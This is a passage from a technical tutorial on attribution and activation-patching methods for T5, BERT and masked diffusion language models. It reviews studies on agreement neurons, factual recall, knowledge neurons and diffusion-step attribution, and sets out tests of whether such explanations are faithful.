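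The same study also uses path patching, which changes only what one component passes to another. The procedure starts at the relevance score and works backwards to find the attention heads that feed into it. *Pathway to Relevance* (2025) applies this procedure to pairs of inputs that differ in a single property, using a cross-encoder, a model that reads the query and the document together.

Even with correct code, a patching result can be misleading if any patch at that position would help. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two controls. One takes the replacement states from a prompt with the same rule but different tokens, and the other patches the same number of attention heads, chosen at random from outside the suspected circuit. For T5, an analyst could similarly replace the state at "bad" with one from an unrelated sentence.

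### Where to patch an encoder-decoder model

Every decoder layer reads the final encoder state at "good", at every output step. With 12 decoder layers and three decoder positions (the start token, "Das" and "ist"), the model can use that one state in 36 places. "Patching the source word" can therefore refer to several different experiments:

| Clean state placed in the corrupted run | Score | Recovered share |
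|---|---|---|
| Final encoder state at "good", for all decoder layers | 2.4 | 80% |
| Keys and values from "good", for decoder layer 8 only | −1.6 | 30% |
| Decoder state at "ist", after layer 8 | 0 | 50% |

The numbers are again illustrative, with a clean score of 4 and a corrupted score of −4. The 80% measures how much the whole decoder gets from that source position. In the Transformers library, the analyst can make this patch by changing one row of `encoder_outputs`.

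The 30% measures what layer 8 gets from the position while the other layers still read the state at "bad". This patch needs hooks on layer 8's cross-attention key and value matrices, and it still affects every decoder position, including the start token and "Das". To change only what layer 8 passes to "ist", the analyst has to patch that layer's cross-attention output at "ist".

The decoder state at "ist" contains information from the prefix and whatever the first eight layers have taken from the source. Layers 9 to 12 attend to the corrupted source again, so patching all three decoder positions after layer 8 may not recover 100%, whereas patching every position after one layer of GPT-2 always does. A low share in the middle of T5's decoder may mean that later layers overwrite the restored information, not that the patched state lacked it.

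Patching the key at "good" changes how much attention the position receives, while patching the value changes the information passed on from that position. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) estimates these effects separately for attention heads in autoregressive models, and the same distinction applies to cross-attention.

*An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (2025) uses it in a small encoder-decoder model. One cross-attention head attends to the source token that the model will write next and passes on that token's identity. To find out which encoder heads supply this head's keys, the study disabled all encoder heads but one and measured how often the cross-attention head still attended to the right token. The account is detailed but covers only one small model, so it doesn't establish that T5 copies or translates words in the same way.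 Larger comparisons of circuit-finding methods rarely help with encoder-decoder models. For example, the four models in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Arora and colleagues use, are all decoder-only.

### Agreement neurons

Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, compared an autoregressive model, XGLM, with multilingual BERT. In a sentence such as "The doctor near the cars (blank) it", they calculated the ratio $y$ of the probability of "observe" to that of "observes". They then gave one neuron the value it has when the subject is "doctors" and measured the relative change in the ratio:

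$$\text{effect} = \frac{y_{\text{patched}} - y}{y} .$$

If the ratio rises from 0.05 to 0.20, the effect is 3. A "neuron" here is apparently one coordinate of a layer's state, because Mueller and colleagues list 9,984 neurons for BERT, which is 768 coordinates times 13 sets of states (12 layers and the embeddings).

They used up to 200 sentences per construction and compared the 30 neurons with the largest effects. Within English, both models used some of the same neurons for different constructions. Across languages, the overlap in XGLM was greater than chance for every pair of constructions. In multilingual BERT, it was mostly no greater than chance, except between some constructions that separate the subject from the verb. Even in XGLM, most agreement neurons were specific to one language.

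Mueller and colleagues also patched growing groups of neurons, starting with those that had the largest effects. The table gives the share of neurons at which the effect peaked when the subject and verb were adjacent:

| Language | Multilingual BERT | XGLM |
|---|---|---|
| English | 8.7% | 16.5% |
| French | 29.8% | 24.0% |
| German | 6.7% | 18.0% |
| Dutch | 2.9% | 37.5% |

They conclude that masked models concentrate agreement in fewer neurons, except in French. In English, for example, the peak came at 5.8% for ordinary BERT and 25.0% for GPT-2.

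In multilingual BERT, Mueller and colleagues found that the effect for adjacent subjects and verbs peaked at about 340 but fell to nearly zero when they patched all the neurons. They infer that many neurons with weak opposing preferences hide the model's sensitivity to grammar. That is possible, but patching neurons as a group also combines singular and plural values in a way that no real sentence does, and the model may react to this combination. The measure also exaggerates changes to very small ratios. If the ratio of the wrong verb's probability to the correct verb's rises from 0.001 to 0.1, the effect is 99, although the correct verb is still ten times as likely.

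The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the causal mask. XGLM has 564 million parameters and multilingual BERT has 110 million, and their training data and tokenizers differ. The top 30 neurons are 0.12% of XGLM's total but 0.30% of BERT's. BERT also sees the words after the blank. Mueller and colleagues suggest that reading from left to right partly explains the differences, but testing this would require training two models that are identical except for the causal mask.

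### Factual recall in mT5

Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, studied how models complete factual sentences such as "The capital of France is". They compared mT5-xl, a multilingual T5 (3.7 billion parameters), with two decoder-only models, XGLM (7.5 billion) and EuroLLM (9 billion). For mT5, the encoder received the sentence with a sentinel in place of the answer, and the decoder received the start token and the same sentinel. If the model wrote an article before the answer, they added the article to the decoder's input.

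The first experiment added noise to the subject, here "France", and then restored parts of the clean run. Restoring feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token helped in EuroLLM's earlier layers and in all of mT5's encoder layers, but not in XGLM. mT5's design may explain part of this difference. Its decoder reads only the final encoder states, so a restoration in any encoder layer can still reach the decoder. In a decoder-only model, a restoration in a late layer may come after the last position has read the subject.

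Fierro and colleagues measured these effects in logits, because measuring them in probabilities overstated the importance of some tokens.

They next blocked attention from the last position to the subject a few layers at a time. In all three models, this did the most damage in the later layers. In mT5, where they blocked cross-attention, the subject mattered mainly after decoder layer 15. Using a vocabulary readout, they found the answer most often in the output of mT5's cross-attention, with peaks at layers 19 and 22. In the decoder-only models, both the attention and the feed-forward layers produced it.

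The third experiment swapped the last position's state between prompts in different languages. For example, Fierro and colleagues took the state from "France's capital is" and put it into "La capital de Alemania es" ("The capital of Germany is"). If the model then answers "Berlin" in English, the state carried the output language but not yet the answer, since only the Spanish prompt mentions Germany.

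They also put the state into "El idioma oficial de Francia es" ("The official language of France is"). The answer "París" would show that the state supplied the relation, "capital of", while the Spanish prompt still determined the language. The table gives the share of prompt pairs with each result when the state came from an English prompt:

| What the patched state supplied | Receiving prompt | XGLM | EuroLLM | mT5 |
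|---|---|---|---|---|
| The output language, but not the answer | Spanish | 26.0% | 34.2% | 21.5% |
| The output language, but not the answer | Russian | 51.4% | 63.5% | 36.1% |
| The relation, but not the language | Spanish | 18.0% | 41.7% | 0.8% |
| The relation, but not the language | Russian | 64.8% | 61.7% | 6.3% |

In the decoder-only models, the last position often contained the relation before it contained the language. In mT5, both arrived at about the same time, the relation in decoder layers 15 to 21 and the language around layers 15 to 19. Fierro and colleagues suggest that mT5 does not need to collect them in stages because every decoder layer reads the same finished encoder states. In a decoder-only model, the states at earlier positions are still changing from layer to layer.

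This explanation fits the design, but the experiment doesn't rule out others. The encoder could have combined the relation and the language before the decoder received either, and Fierro and colleagues leave open whether the two are entangled in mT5. Layer 15 of mT5's decoder is hard to compare with layer 15 of XGLM, because the source has already passed through 24 encoder layers. The models also differ in size, training data and training task. Each model was tested only on facts it had completed correctly, and mT5's templates could have the answer in the middle of the sentence.

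### Knowledge neurons in BERT

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for individual neurons behind facts such as "The capital of Ireland is (blank)". They defined a neuron as one of the 3,072 intermediate values in each of BERT's 12 feed-forward layers, taken at the masked position. They used integrated gradients to score each neuron's contribution to the probability of the correct answer, moving the neuron's value from zero to its actual value in 20 steps. To filter out neurons that respond to the wording, they kept only those with high scores across most prompts for the same fact.

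This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. Pairs of facts shared 1.23 neurons on average if they had the same relation and 0.09 if they had different relations. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their values raised it by 31.17%. When neurons were chosen by their activation alone, zeroing them lowered the probability by 1.47% and doubling them lowered it by 1.27%.

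These changes are relative, so a fall of 29% would lower a probability of 0.60 to 0.43, which may leave the answer ranked first. Zero is also an artificial value, unlike the values that Mueller and colleagues took from another sentence.

Dai and colleagues then tried to replace facts by editing the weights that these neurons control. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons.

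*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same search to grammar. It found one neuron in BERT for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". Suppressing the plural neuron lowered the probability of plural words such as "several", but it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can describe a singular noun too. The neuron seems to track which words usually occur together as well as a rule of grammar.

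Suppressing the neurons also rarely changed BERT's choice. Across four sets of sentences, accuracy fell by at most 5.2 percentage points. Niu and colleagues cite a separate evaluation, on models including T5-XL, in which editing facts by this method succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. They conclude that the neurons influence which words the model produces but do not store knowledge.

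Dai and colleagues' results show that a few neurons affect the probability of an answer. They don't establish that those neurons store the fact, because a component can pass on information that earlier layers retrieved. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes this point about activation patching in general and proposes swapping weights instead of activations to find the parameters responsible.

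## Masked models that generate text by denoising

A masked diffusion model writes whole texts with the kind of network that BERT uses to fill single blanks. *CAI-DLLM* (2026) describes the procedure. The program puts a row of mask tokens after the prompt and repeats these steps until no blanks are left:

1. The model predicts a distribution over the vocabulary at every blank.
2. A decoding rule selects some of the blanks, for example those with the most confident predictions, and writes the predicted tokens there.
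3. The partly filled text becomes the input for the next pass.

Each round is a denoising step. In the standard version, a token stays fixed once the model has written it, according to *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

BERT learned from texts with about 15% of the tokens selected for prediction, but a model that starts from nothing but blanks also needs practice with nearly empty texts. Its training therefore draws a masking rate $t$ between 0 and 1 and masks each token with probability $t$. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, write the loss as

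$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} -\log p(x_i \mid x_t)\right],$$

where $x_t$ is the partly masked text and $M$ is the set of masked positions. Visible positions don't enter the loss at all.

Papers number the denoising steps in opposite directions. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens* uses $x_0$ for the fully masked text, while *Taming Masked Diffusion Language Models via Consistency Trajectory Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it for the finished text. Below, lower step numbers always refer to earlier steps in the generation.

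### Why the last pass is not enough

Suppose the prompt is "Translate to French: 'The dog is black.'" and the model fills four blanks in three passes:

| Pass | Output text in the model's input | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (blank) (blank) (blank) (blank) | chien |
| 2 | (blank) chien (blank) (blank) | Le, noir |
| 3 | Le chien (blank) noir | est |

An attribution for the last pass explains only "est". The model wrote "noir" in pass 2, so explaining that choice requires the log-probability of "noir" in pass 2, while its position was still masked. In pass 3, "noir" is already in the input. The model still returns a logit for it there, but may just be copying the word, as BERT may at an unmasked position.

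The tokens filled in so far serve as context, like a decoder's prefix, but they can be on both sides of a blank. Here "noir" can influence the prediction of "est" from the right. "Le" and "noir" can't influence each other's prediction, because the model predicted both in the same pass, when both positions were still blank.

The analyst can't tell from the finished text alone in what order the model filled the blanks, so they have to save the partly filled text at every step and rerun the model on each saved version.

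### One state, one stage or the whole output

Nguyen applies the Attribution Contract to these models with the prompt "The capital of France is" and the answer "Paris". The example leads to three different questions:

| Question | Explained score | What can receive credit |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the model predict this at one intermediate state? | log-probability of that state, given the prompt and earlier states | prompt and earlier states |
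| Which stage settled on "Paris" rather than another capital? | change in the log-probability of the output when one stage is disturbed | denoising steps |
| Which prompt words led to "Paris"? | log-probability of the whole output, given the prompt | prompt |

The question about a single state is the most similar to attribution in BERT. The analyst takes the text saved for that state, chooses a token that the model filled in during that pass, and explains the token's log-probability at the masked position.

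To measure how much a denoising step contributes to the output, the analyst has to disturb that step and let the generation continue to the end. Deleting words doesn't isolate the effect of a step. *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does something similar to disturbing a step by masking tokens again partway through generation. In three runs of 32 steps with the 8-billion-parameter model LLaDA, the final text depended most on a window of steps that was not at the start. The paper doesn't claim that this result holds generally.

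*Not All Denoising Steps Are Equal* (2026) also reports a peak at intermediate masking rates, where small and large models' predictions for the same partly masked texts differed most. This shows where model size most affects predictions, but a particular answer may be decided at a different step.

Explaining the whole output requires its probability, and a masked diffusion model has no fixed order in which to multiply the probabilities of the tokens. One workable score keeps the recorded order and adds up the log-probability of each token in the pass that wrote it:

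$$S(x) = \sum_k \sum_{i \in C_k} \log p(y_i \mid x, z_k),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $z_k$ is the partly filled text before pass $k$, and $C_k$ is the set of positions filled in that pass. In the French example, this is the log-probability of "chien" in pass 1, plus those of "Le" and "noir" in pass 2 and "est" in pass 3. To measure the effect of "black", the analyst deletes it from the prompt and replays the same three passes with the same tokens written at each one.

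If the model chose a new order after the deletion, a change in probability could come from the deletion, the new order, or both. The order alone can change the probability, as it did for the two pieces of "souvenir" in BERT. Nguyen likewise recommends scoring the original output again, which for these models means running the whole chain.

### Diffusion Layer Integrated Gradients

Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, adapt integrated gradients to a chosen layer and denoising step. Their method, Diffusion Layer Integrated Gradients (DLIG), measures how much the prompt supports the text written so far. The score at step $t$ is

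$$F_t = \sum_i m_i \log p_t(y_i),$$

where $y_i$ is the output token at position $i$ and $m_i$ is 1 if the position counts and 0 otherwise. By default, the positions that count are those the model has already filled. In two of their three experiments, Aswal and Hudelot adjust the score for the growing number of such tokens.

The baseline replaces every prompt token with the mask token and keeps the generated tokens fixed. Let $a$ be the states after layer $\ell$ with the real prompt, and $a'$ the states with the masked prompt. The attribution is

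$$\mathrm{DLIG}_t^{(\ell)} = (a - a') \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial a}\big(a' + \alpha(a - a')\big)\, d\alpha ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Adding up the coordinates gives one score per position, and completeness holds for each layer and step separately: the scores at all positions sum to $F_t$ with the prompt minus $F_t$ with the masked prompt.

Suppose the score is −0.5 with the prompt and −4.5 without it. DLIG divides this change of 4 separately at each layer, so adding the results for several layers would count it several times.

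"All positions" includes the generated ones. In the input embeddings, only the prompt positions differ between the two runs. After the first attention layer, the generated positions differ too, because they have taken in information from the prompt. The prompt positions might therefore receive 3 of the 4 points at an early layer and 1 at a late one. In an example from the paper, the prompt's attributions shrink with depth, which may be partly due to this movement of information. States in deeper layers also mix information from several words, so a score at a prompt position isn't strictly a score for the word there.

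Another weakness of the default score is that it covers tokens already visible in the input. It shows how the prompt supports a word after the model has written it, which may differ from why the model wrote it. DLIG can also score a fixed target text, including positions that are still blank, which comes closer to explaining why the model chose a word.

Aswal and Hudelot tested completeness on one 12-step generation. With 1,000 points along the path, the error stayed below 1% at all 72 combinations of layer and step. But their experiments used only 12 points, and they don't report the error for that setting. Even with 12 points, explaining one text takes 4,608 gradient calculations for 12 layers and 32 steps.

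### Filling in a missing sentence

All the experiments use DiffuGPT-M, a masked diffusion model with 355 million parameters adapted from GPT-2. It kept GPT-2's offset, so it predicts each blank from the state one position earlier, rather than from the state at the blank itself as BERT does.

In the infilling task, the model is given the first two and last two sentences of a five-sentence story and generates the third. Across 1,000 stories, DLIG assigned attribution to the text on both sides of the gap, with the highest scores next to it. The average absolute attribution was 34.18 on the left and 32.47 on the right.

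The left side therefore received 51% of the total. The difference is statistically significant by a wide margin, but the test treats 28,514 combinations of story and step as separate cases, although many come from the same story. The direction also reversed when Aswal and Hudelot scored the original third sentence instead of the model's own. The right side then received more credit, with an average right-to-left ratio of 1.12. They suggest that the story's real continuation fits the original sentence more closely. Any leftward preference might also come from GPT-2, which learned to predict from the left only. The evidence that the model uses both sides is stronger than the evidence that it favors the left.

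Attribution to the context fell overall, from 102.0 at step 1 to 63.9 at step 63. The paper reports that the model relied more on the context late in the generation, and attribution did rise between step 39, when it was 59.4, and step 63. The step 1 figure is less certain because only 124 stories had a written token to score at that step, compared with all 1,000 at the later steps.

The generated sentences were also poor. ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a text shares with a reference, is about 12% in one of the paper's tables and averages 0.212 in another. With either score, the attributions mostly describe how the model produced a sentence unlike the original. The amount of attribution to the context didn't distinguish better sentences from worse ones at any step.

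### Wrong answers with the right facts

The second task tests multi-step reasoning. Each prompt contains made-up facts such as "Every yerpus is a zumpus", a statement of what kind of thing Bob is, and a question about which of two further categories he belongs to. The correct answer follows from a chain of two to five facts, and the other facts are distractions. Aswal and Hudelot fine-tuned the model on this task and examined whether it failed because it relied on the wrong facts.

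For each prompt, they computed DLIG for the correct answer and for the same sentence with the wrong option, and took the difference as a contrastive attribution. They measured what share of the positive scores fell on the facts in the correct chain and compared it with the chain's share of all fact tokens.

| Outcome | Cases | Share on the correct chain, above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Correct option | 286 | 15.0 percentage points |
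| Wrong option | 69 | 13.8 percentage points |

The difference between the two groups was not significant. Aswal and Hudelot conclude that the model located the relevant facts even when it answered wrongly, so the error arose in how it used them.

This fits the numbers, but the evidence covers only one kind of failure. The analysis leaves out 145 answers that named the wrong subject or a category that wasn't an option, twice as many as the failures it includes. In the included failures, the model often cited a chain of its own. Where that chain differed from the correct one, the two received similar attribution, so the model hadn't clearly relied more on the correct facts than on the ones it cited. A more direct test would be to change a fact in the correct chain and check whether the wrong answer changes. Aswal and Hudelot describe DLIG's results as hypotheses that need such interventions.

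A third experiment, on whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows the limits of the default score. The model answered "yes" too often, getting 90.8% of the same-meaning pairs right but only 36.4% of the different-meaning pairs. The average depth of the attribution was layer 7.0 of 24 for both answers, which is evidence against the idea that "yes" comes from shallower processing. But at the first analysed step, 93% of the examples had no attribution, because the model hadn't written an answer yet. The model's confidence in "yes" was already high by then, so DLIG with this score couldn't be used to study the bias when it first appeared.

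### Tracing a fact through layers and steps

Activation patching gains a time dimension too. Yao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *TimeROME-DLM*, trace how a model recalls a fact. Their clean, corrupted and patched runs are complete generations from the same prompt. The corrupted run adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, for example a person's name, at every step, and the patched run restores the subject's clean states at one layer $\ell$ and one step $k$. The effect at a later step $k'$ is

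$$\mathrm{TIE}(\ell, k, k') = \log p_{k'}^{\text{patched}}(o) - \log p_{k'}^{\text{corrupted}}(o),$$

where $o$ is the correct answer. Yao and colleagues average this over all later steps, with less weight on distant ones.

They applied the method to LLaDA-8B-Base, which has 32 layers, using eight steps per generation. Averaged over eight facts from a set of invented biographies, the effect was concentrated in layers 8 to 19 at steps 1 and 2, counting from 0. Restoring the full state after a layer had a much larger effect than restoring only the output of its attention or feed-forward part. That comparison is uneven, since the full state also contains everything that earlier layers added.

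The concentration in early steps comes partly from how effects are measured. A standard masked diffusion model passes only tokens from one step to the next and recomputes all its hidden states at each step. Restoring a state at step $k$ can therefore affect later steps only by changing which tokens the model writes. An early patch can affect more of the output because most of the text is still unwritten, whereas a patch at the last step has no later steps to affect. This doesn't explain why the peak came at steps 1 and 2 rather than at step 0.

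The same fact gives an exact test of the code. If the patched and corrupted runs have written the same tokens by some step after the patch, and both use the same noise, their predictions at that step must be identical. The predictions can differ if the software stores states between steps to save time.

Yao and colleagues also let each run generate its own tokens, so the clean states may come from a text that differs from the corrupted one in more than the subject. Forcing all the runs to use the same tokens would remove this difference. But a patch affects later steps only through the tokens generated, so the analyst could then measure its effect only within the patched step.

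The next experiment was meant to make the model forget 40 facts by adding a correction to the layer 19 states at every step. The strongest version lowered the log-probability of those facts from −35.7 to −118.9, but it also lowered that of facts the model was supposed to keep, from −34.8 to −89.1. A gentler version lowered them by 1.9 and 1.6, respectively. Layer 19 clearly affects what the model can recall, but neither version shows that the layer holds these particular facts.

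Yao and colleagues contrast their result with the single early feed-forward site that earlier work found in autoregressive models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) instead found the same two sites in all four models in which it traced facts across layers, including LLaDA, Dream and an autoregressive Qwen model. One site was at the subject's last token in the early to middle layers, mainly in the feed-forward parts, and the other was at the answer position in the upper layers, mainly in attention. The early peak was weaker in the masked models, which suggests that more components contribute. Dream started from Qwen's weights and could have inherited the pattern, but LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch.

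*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found a similar early peak at the subject in both LLaDA and Dream, with 432 cases for Dream. The blank became important only in the last few layers. On this evidence, the important locations within the network look much like those in autoregressive models. *TimeROME-DLM* adds the time axis, but the evidence for that so far comes from eight facts in one model.

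### Completeness errors and discrete choices

Nguyen tested how well integrated gradients satisfies completeness on Steerling-8B, a masked diffusion model from Guide Labs. For the base model, the error relative to the total change in the score fell from 47% with 32 steps along the path to 26% with 128 and 18% with 256. For a version tuned to follow instructions, the error reached 13% with 2,048 steps, although it rose slightly twice as the number of steps increased.

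The comparison model was OLMoE, whose sub-networks are called experts. Its median error moved up and down:

| Steps along the path | Experts chosen again at every step | Experts fixed at their actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

With 20 steps and the experts chosen again each time, the error was 56%, so going from 20 to 50 steps made it worse.

Switching between experts causes jumps in a model's output that gradients don't capture. For example, a model might use one expert that outputs 0 when the input is below 0.5 and another that outputs 1 when it is above. Moving the input from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1, but the gradient is zero on both sides of the jump, so integrated gradients assigns the input zero attribution no matter how many steps it uses. Fixing the expert removes the jump, but the attribution then leaves out the input's effect on which expert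 is chosen.

A masked diffusion model also makes a discrete choice when it selects which blanks to fill. This choice does not interrupt the path, because it happens between passes and Nguyen replays the recorded order. Nguyen takes this as evidence that the generation process affects completeness.

Nguyen acknowledges that the comparison can't isolate that process, because the two models also differ in architecture, size and training data. The unstable errors come from expert routing, which many autoregressive models don't have and some masked diffusion models do, including LLaDA-MoE, one of the models that Yao and colleagues edited. Testing an autoregressive model without experts and a masked diffusion model with them would separate the two explanations. With its experts fixed, OLMoE's error at 200 steps was already about the same as Steerling's at 256.

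### Is the mask token a natural baseline?

Madsen and colleagues, who built Steerling at Guide Labs, argue that masked training solves the problem of choosing a baseline. In their view, a baseline is meaningful only if the model has learned to treat it as absent information. Most autoregressive models never learned to treat a vector of zeros or a padding token this way. A masked diffusion model encounters masked positions throughout training, so it learns that the mask token means "no information here". For Steerling, they therefore run integrated gradients from the mask token's embedding to the actual token's embedding.

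Guide Labs, where Nguyen also works, has a commercial interest in this argument. The argument is still reasonable and is consistent with Enguehard's better results for BERT with a mask baseline. Nguyen's completeness tests aren't evidence for or against it, because their stated baseline is a vector of zeros.

The argument for using the mask token is strongest for deletion, because the model saw masked tokens in training. It is weaker for integrated gradients, where the path from mask to word passes through mixtures of the two that the model was not trained on. Madsen and colleagues nevertheless extend the argument to this method, describing the whole path as a series of states that the model saw in training.

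Instruction tuning can also make a masked prompt less typical of the model's training inputs. When developers train a masked diffusion model to follow instructions, they normally mask only parts of the response and leave the prompt intact, as *Taming Masked Diffusion Language Models* describes. DLIG's baseline pairs a fully masked prompt with a partly written response, an input that would then have appeared only in pretraining, if at all.

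Mask tokens may also carry information. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) notes that the proportion of blanks indicates how far generation has progressed, and cites a finding by Wen and colleagues that the number of blanks strongly influences performance. Suppose a text has 20 prompt tokens and 20 output tokens, and the model has written 10 of the output tokens. Masking the whole prompt raises the proportion of blanks from 25% to 75%, so the input may look like a much earlier stage of generation. Part of the change in the score could come from this shift rather than from the missing words. Masking one prompt token at a time is a useful comparison because it raises the proportion only to 27.5%.

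Results from Steerling also don't automatically apply to models such as LLaDA, because Steerling attends in both directions only within a block of tokens and uses a causal mask across blocks. A word in a later block therefore can't receive credit for a prediction in an earlier one, even if the word was already in the text when the model made the prediction.

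## Testing whether an explanation can be trusted

An explanation can be wrong because the code has a bug, or because the method misrepresents the model even when the code is correct. Checking the code first makes sense because a bug can invalidate every later test.

### Checking the code

Aswal and Hudelot published the checks they ran on DLIG, their attribution method for masked diffusion models. Most of these checks also work for T5 and BERT.

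DLIG uses a hook to replace a layer's states with points on the path from the baseline to the actual input. At both ends of the path, the replacements are states that the model computes without the hook, so the score must match that of a plain forward pass. The scores matched to floating-point precision at all 72 combinations of layer and denoising step.

For completeness, they accept an error if

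$$\Big|\sum_i a_i - \Delta F\Big| \le 0.005 + 0.01\,|\Delta F| ,$$

where $\Delta F$ is the score at the input minus the score at the baseline. A change of 4 allows an error of 0.045, and a change of 0.1 allows 0.006. The fixed 0.005 is necessary because the error depends on how the gradient varies along the path, so it doesn't vanish when the change in score is close to zero.

With 1,000 points along the path, the largest error was 0.0071 for a change of about 0.89, roughly half the allowed error. The relative error fell for every combination when the number of points increased from 200 to 1,000, as it should if the code approximates the integral correctly.

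The experiments used only 12 points. Aswal and Hudelot expect the error to be inversely proportional to the number of points, in which case the worst error of 0.8% at 1,000 points would be about 66% at 12. Extrapolating that far is unreliable, but the possibility of such a large error is a good reason to repeat the check with the experiment's settings. Choosing better points can also reduce the error. DLIG takes the gradient at the end of each interval. For $F = x^2$ between 0 and 1, 12 such points give a total of 1.083 instead of 1, while the 12 midpoints give exactly 1.

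Completeness can hold even if the model runs with the wrong attention mask. For example, a diffusion model adapted from GPT-2 might still have GPT-2's causal mask, and its attributions would add up correctly. Aswal and Hudelot therefore checked the attention weights of an early position in the first layer. Later positions received 92.4% of the weight, but a causal mask would have given them zero. BERT and T5's encoder should also give later positions some weight, while T5's decoder self-attention should give them none.

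A completeness check can't detect an off-by-one error either. To test the alignment, Aswal and Hudelot compared the model's top prediction with the token already written at each filled position, and the two matched 78.9% of the time. They don't state a passing threshold, and the figure is hard to judge on its own. Repeating the comparison one position to the left and one to the right would help, because the correct alignment should have by far the highest match rate.

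T5 allows a stricter test. If the decoder generated its output by always choosing the most probable token, then feeding that output back with teacher forcing must reproduce every token, except where the top two tokens are nearly tied in probability.

DLIG also saves time by restarting the model at the layer whose states it has changed, instead of running it from the beginning. The two methods gave identical attributions at every layer tested. Restarting is simple in a model based on GPT-2, which adds position information only at the input. Hugging Face's T5 computes its position biases in the first layer and passes them to later layers, so they have to be supplied when restarting at a later layer.

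An analyst can check attribution code by running it on a model whose correct attributions are known. In a linear model, the integrated gradients attribution of each input is its weight times its difference from the baseline. Nguyen's code recovered these values and satisfied completeness to within 0.001%, so the large completeness errors in the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE were unlikely to come from a bug in the code.

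### Deletion and insertion

If an attribution is faithful, deleting the tokens with the highest attribution should lower the explained score more than deleting other tokens. A deletion test removes tokens from highest to lowest attribution and records the score after each step. An insertion test starts with all eligible tokens absent and restores them in the same order. If the ranking is good, the score falls quickly in the deletion test and rises quickly in the insertion test.

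The two most common measures, according to Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. If $R_k$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scoring tokens, they are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = F(x) - F(x \setminus R_k), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = F(x) - F(R_k).$$

Here $F(x \setminus R_k)$ is the score without those tokens, and $F(R_k)$ is the score with only those tokens. High comprehensiveness is good because it means that deleting the tokens lowered the score substantially. Low sufficiency is good because it means that the selected tokens alone almost reproduce the original score.

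Suppose T5 gives "noir" a probability of 0.90 when it translates "The dog is black". One attribution ranks "black" first and another ranks "dog" first. With $k=1$ and illustrative probabilities, the results are:

| Top-ranked word | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only it | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| black | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| dog | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.87 |

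The attribution that ranks "black" first is better on both measures, but the measures can also disagree. Suppose a film review contains both "great" and "wonderful", and a classifier gives it a 0.95 probability of being positive. Deleting either word lowers this to 0.93, and deleting both lowers it to 0.40. Comprehensiveness is only 0.02 for "great" alone but 0.55 for the two words together. If keeping only "great" gives a probability of 0.90, its sufficiency is 0.05, which is very good. Testing several values of $k$ and reporting both measures reveals this duplicated evidence.

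Deleting almost any token may lower the score, so the fall needs to be compared with a baseline. Nguyen compared the integrated gradients ranking for OLMoE with five random orders, deleting or restoring 12 positions. The attribution ranking was better than random for 91% of the explained tokens under deletion and 78% under insertion. Beating random orders is a weak test, and the percentages don't show how large the advantage was or whether a simpler method would have done as well. If the test deleted tokens such as the beginning-of-text marker, some of the success could also come from them, because removing such a token might disrupt any prediction.

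Completeness error was a poor predictor of which rankings would pass. Its rank correlation with the advantage over random was −0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion, so larger errors went with only slightly worse rankings. The link can be weak because completeness depends only on the sum of the scores. If the correct scores are 3, 1 and 0, the reversed scores 0, 1 and 3 have the same sum, so they satisfy completeness with the wrong ranking. Halving the correct scores gives a completeness error of 50% but leaves the ranking intact. Deletion is therefore a better check of the ranking than completeness, which is a good check of the integration.

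### Adapting the tests to T5 and BERT

A deletion test for T5 or BERT should remove only eligible tokens and rescore the original output, as Nguyen recommends. Some earlier studies of translation models instead measured the fall in BLEU, which compares a translation's word sequences with those of a reference. If the model generates a new translation after each deletion, the fall in BLEU doesn't test an attribution for the original translation.

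T5 needs separate tests of the source and the decoder prefix, each with its own random orders for comparison. The source test keeps the original prefix, and the prefix test keeps the original encoder output.

Combining the two tests can hide errors in how the attribution ranks source tokens. If an attribution for "noir" gives most credit to the prefix "Le chien est", deleting the top three tokens removes only that prefix. The probability of "noir" may fall sharply even if the attribution ranked the source token "The" above "black".

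A deletion test for BERT masks the context words in order of attribution, while the word being predicted stays masked throughout. When the predicted word is "dog" in "my dog is hairy", the insertion test starts with all four words masked and restores the context words one by one.

In all these tests, the score may fall partly because the text has become unusual. An attribution method that gives high scores to tokens whose removal makes a sentence look strange would then do well for the wrong reason. Random deletions also make text strange, but not necessarily as strange, so comparing with a random order doesn't fully solve the problem.

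The mask token reduces this problem for BERT only at low masking rates, because BERT's training replaced about 12% of the tokens with masks, while a full deletion test goes up to 100%. In a 100-token passage with one blank, masking ten more tokens gives 11% masks, which is close to the training rate, but masking fifty more gives 51%. In a four-word sentence, masking one word gives 25%, not counting the special tokens. Results from the early part of the test are therefore more reliable, and short sentences may have no reliable part. Masked diffusion models are less affected because they train on all masking rates.

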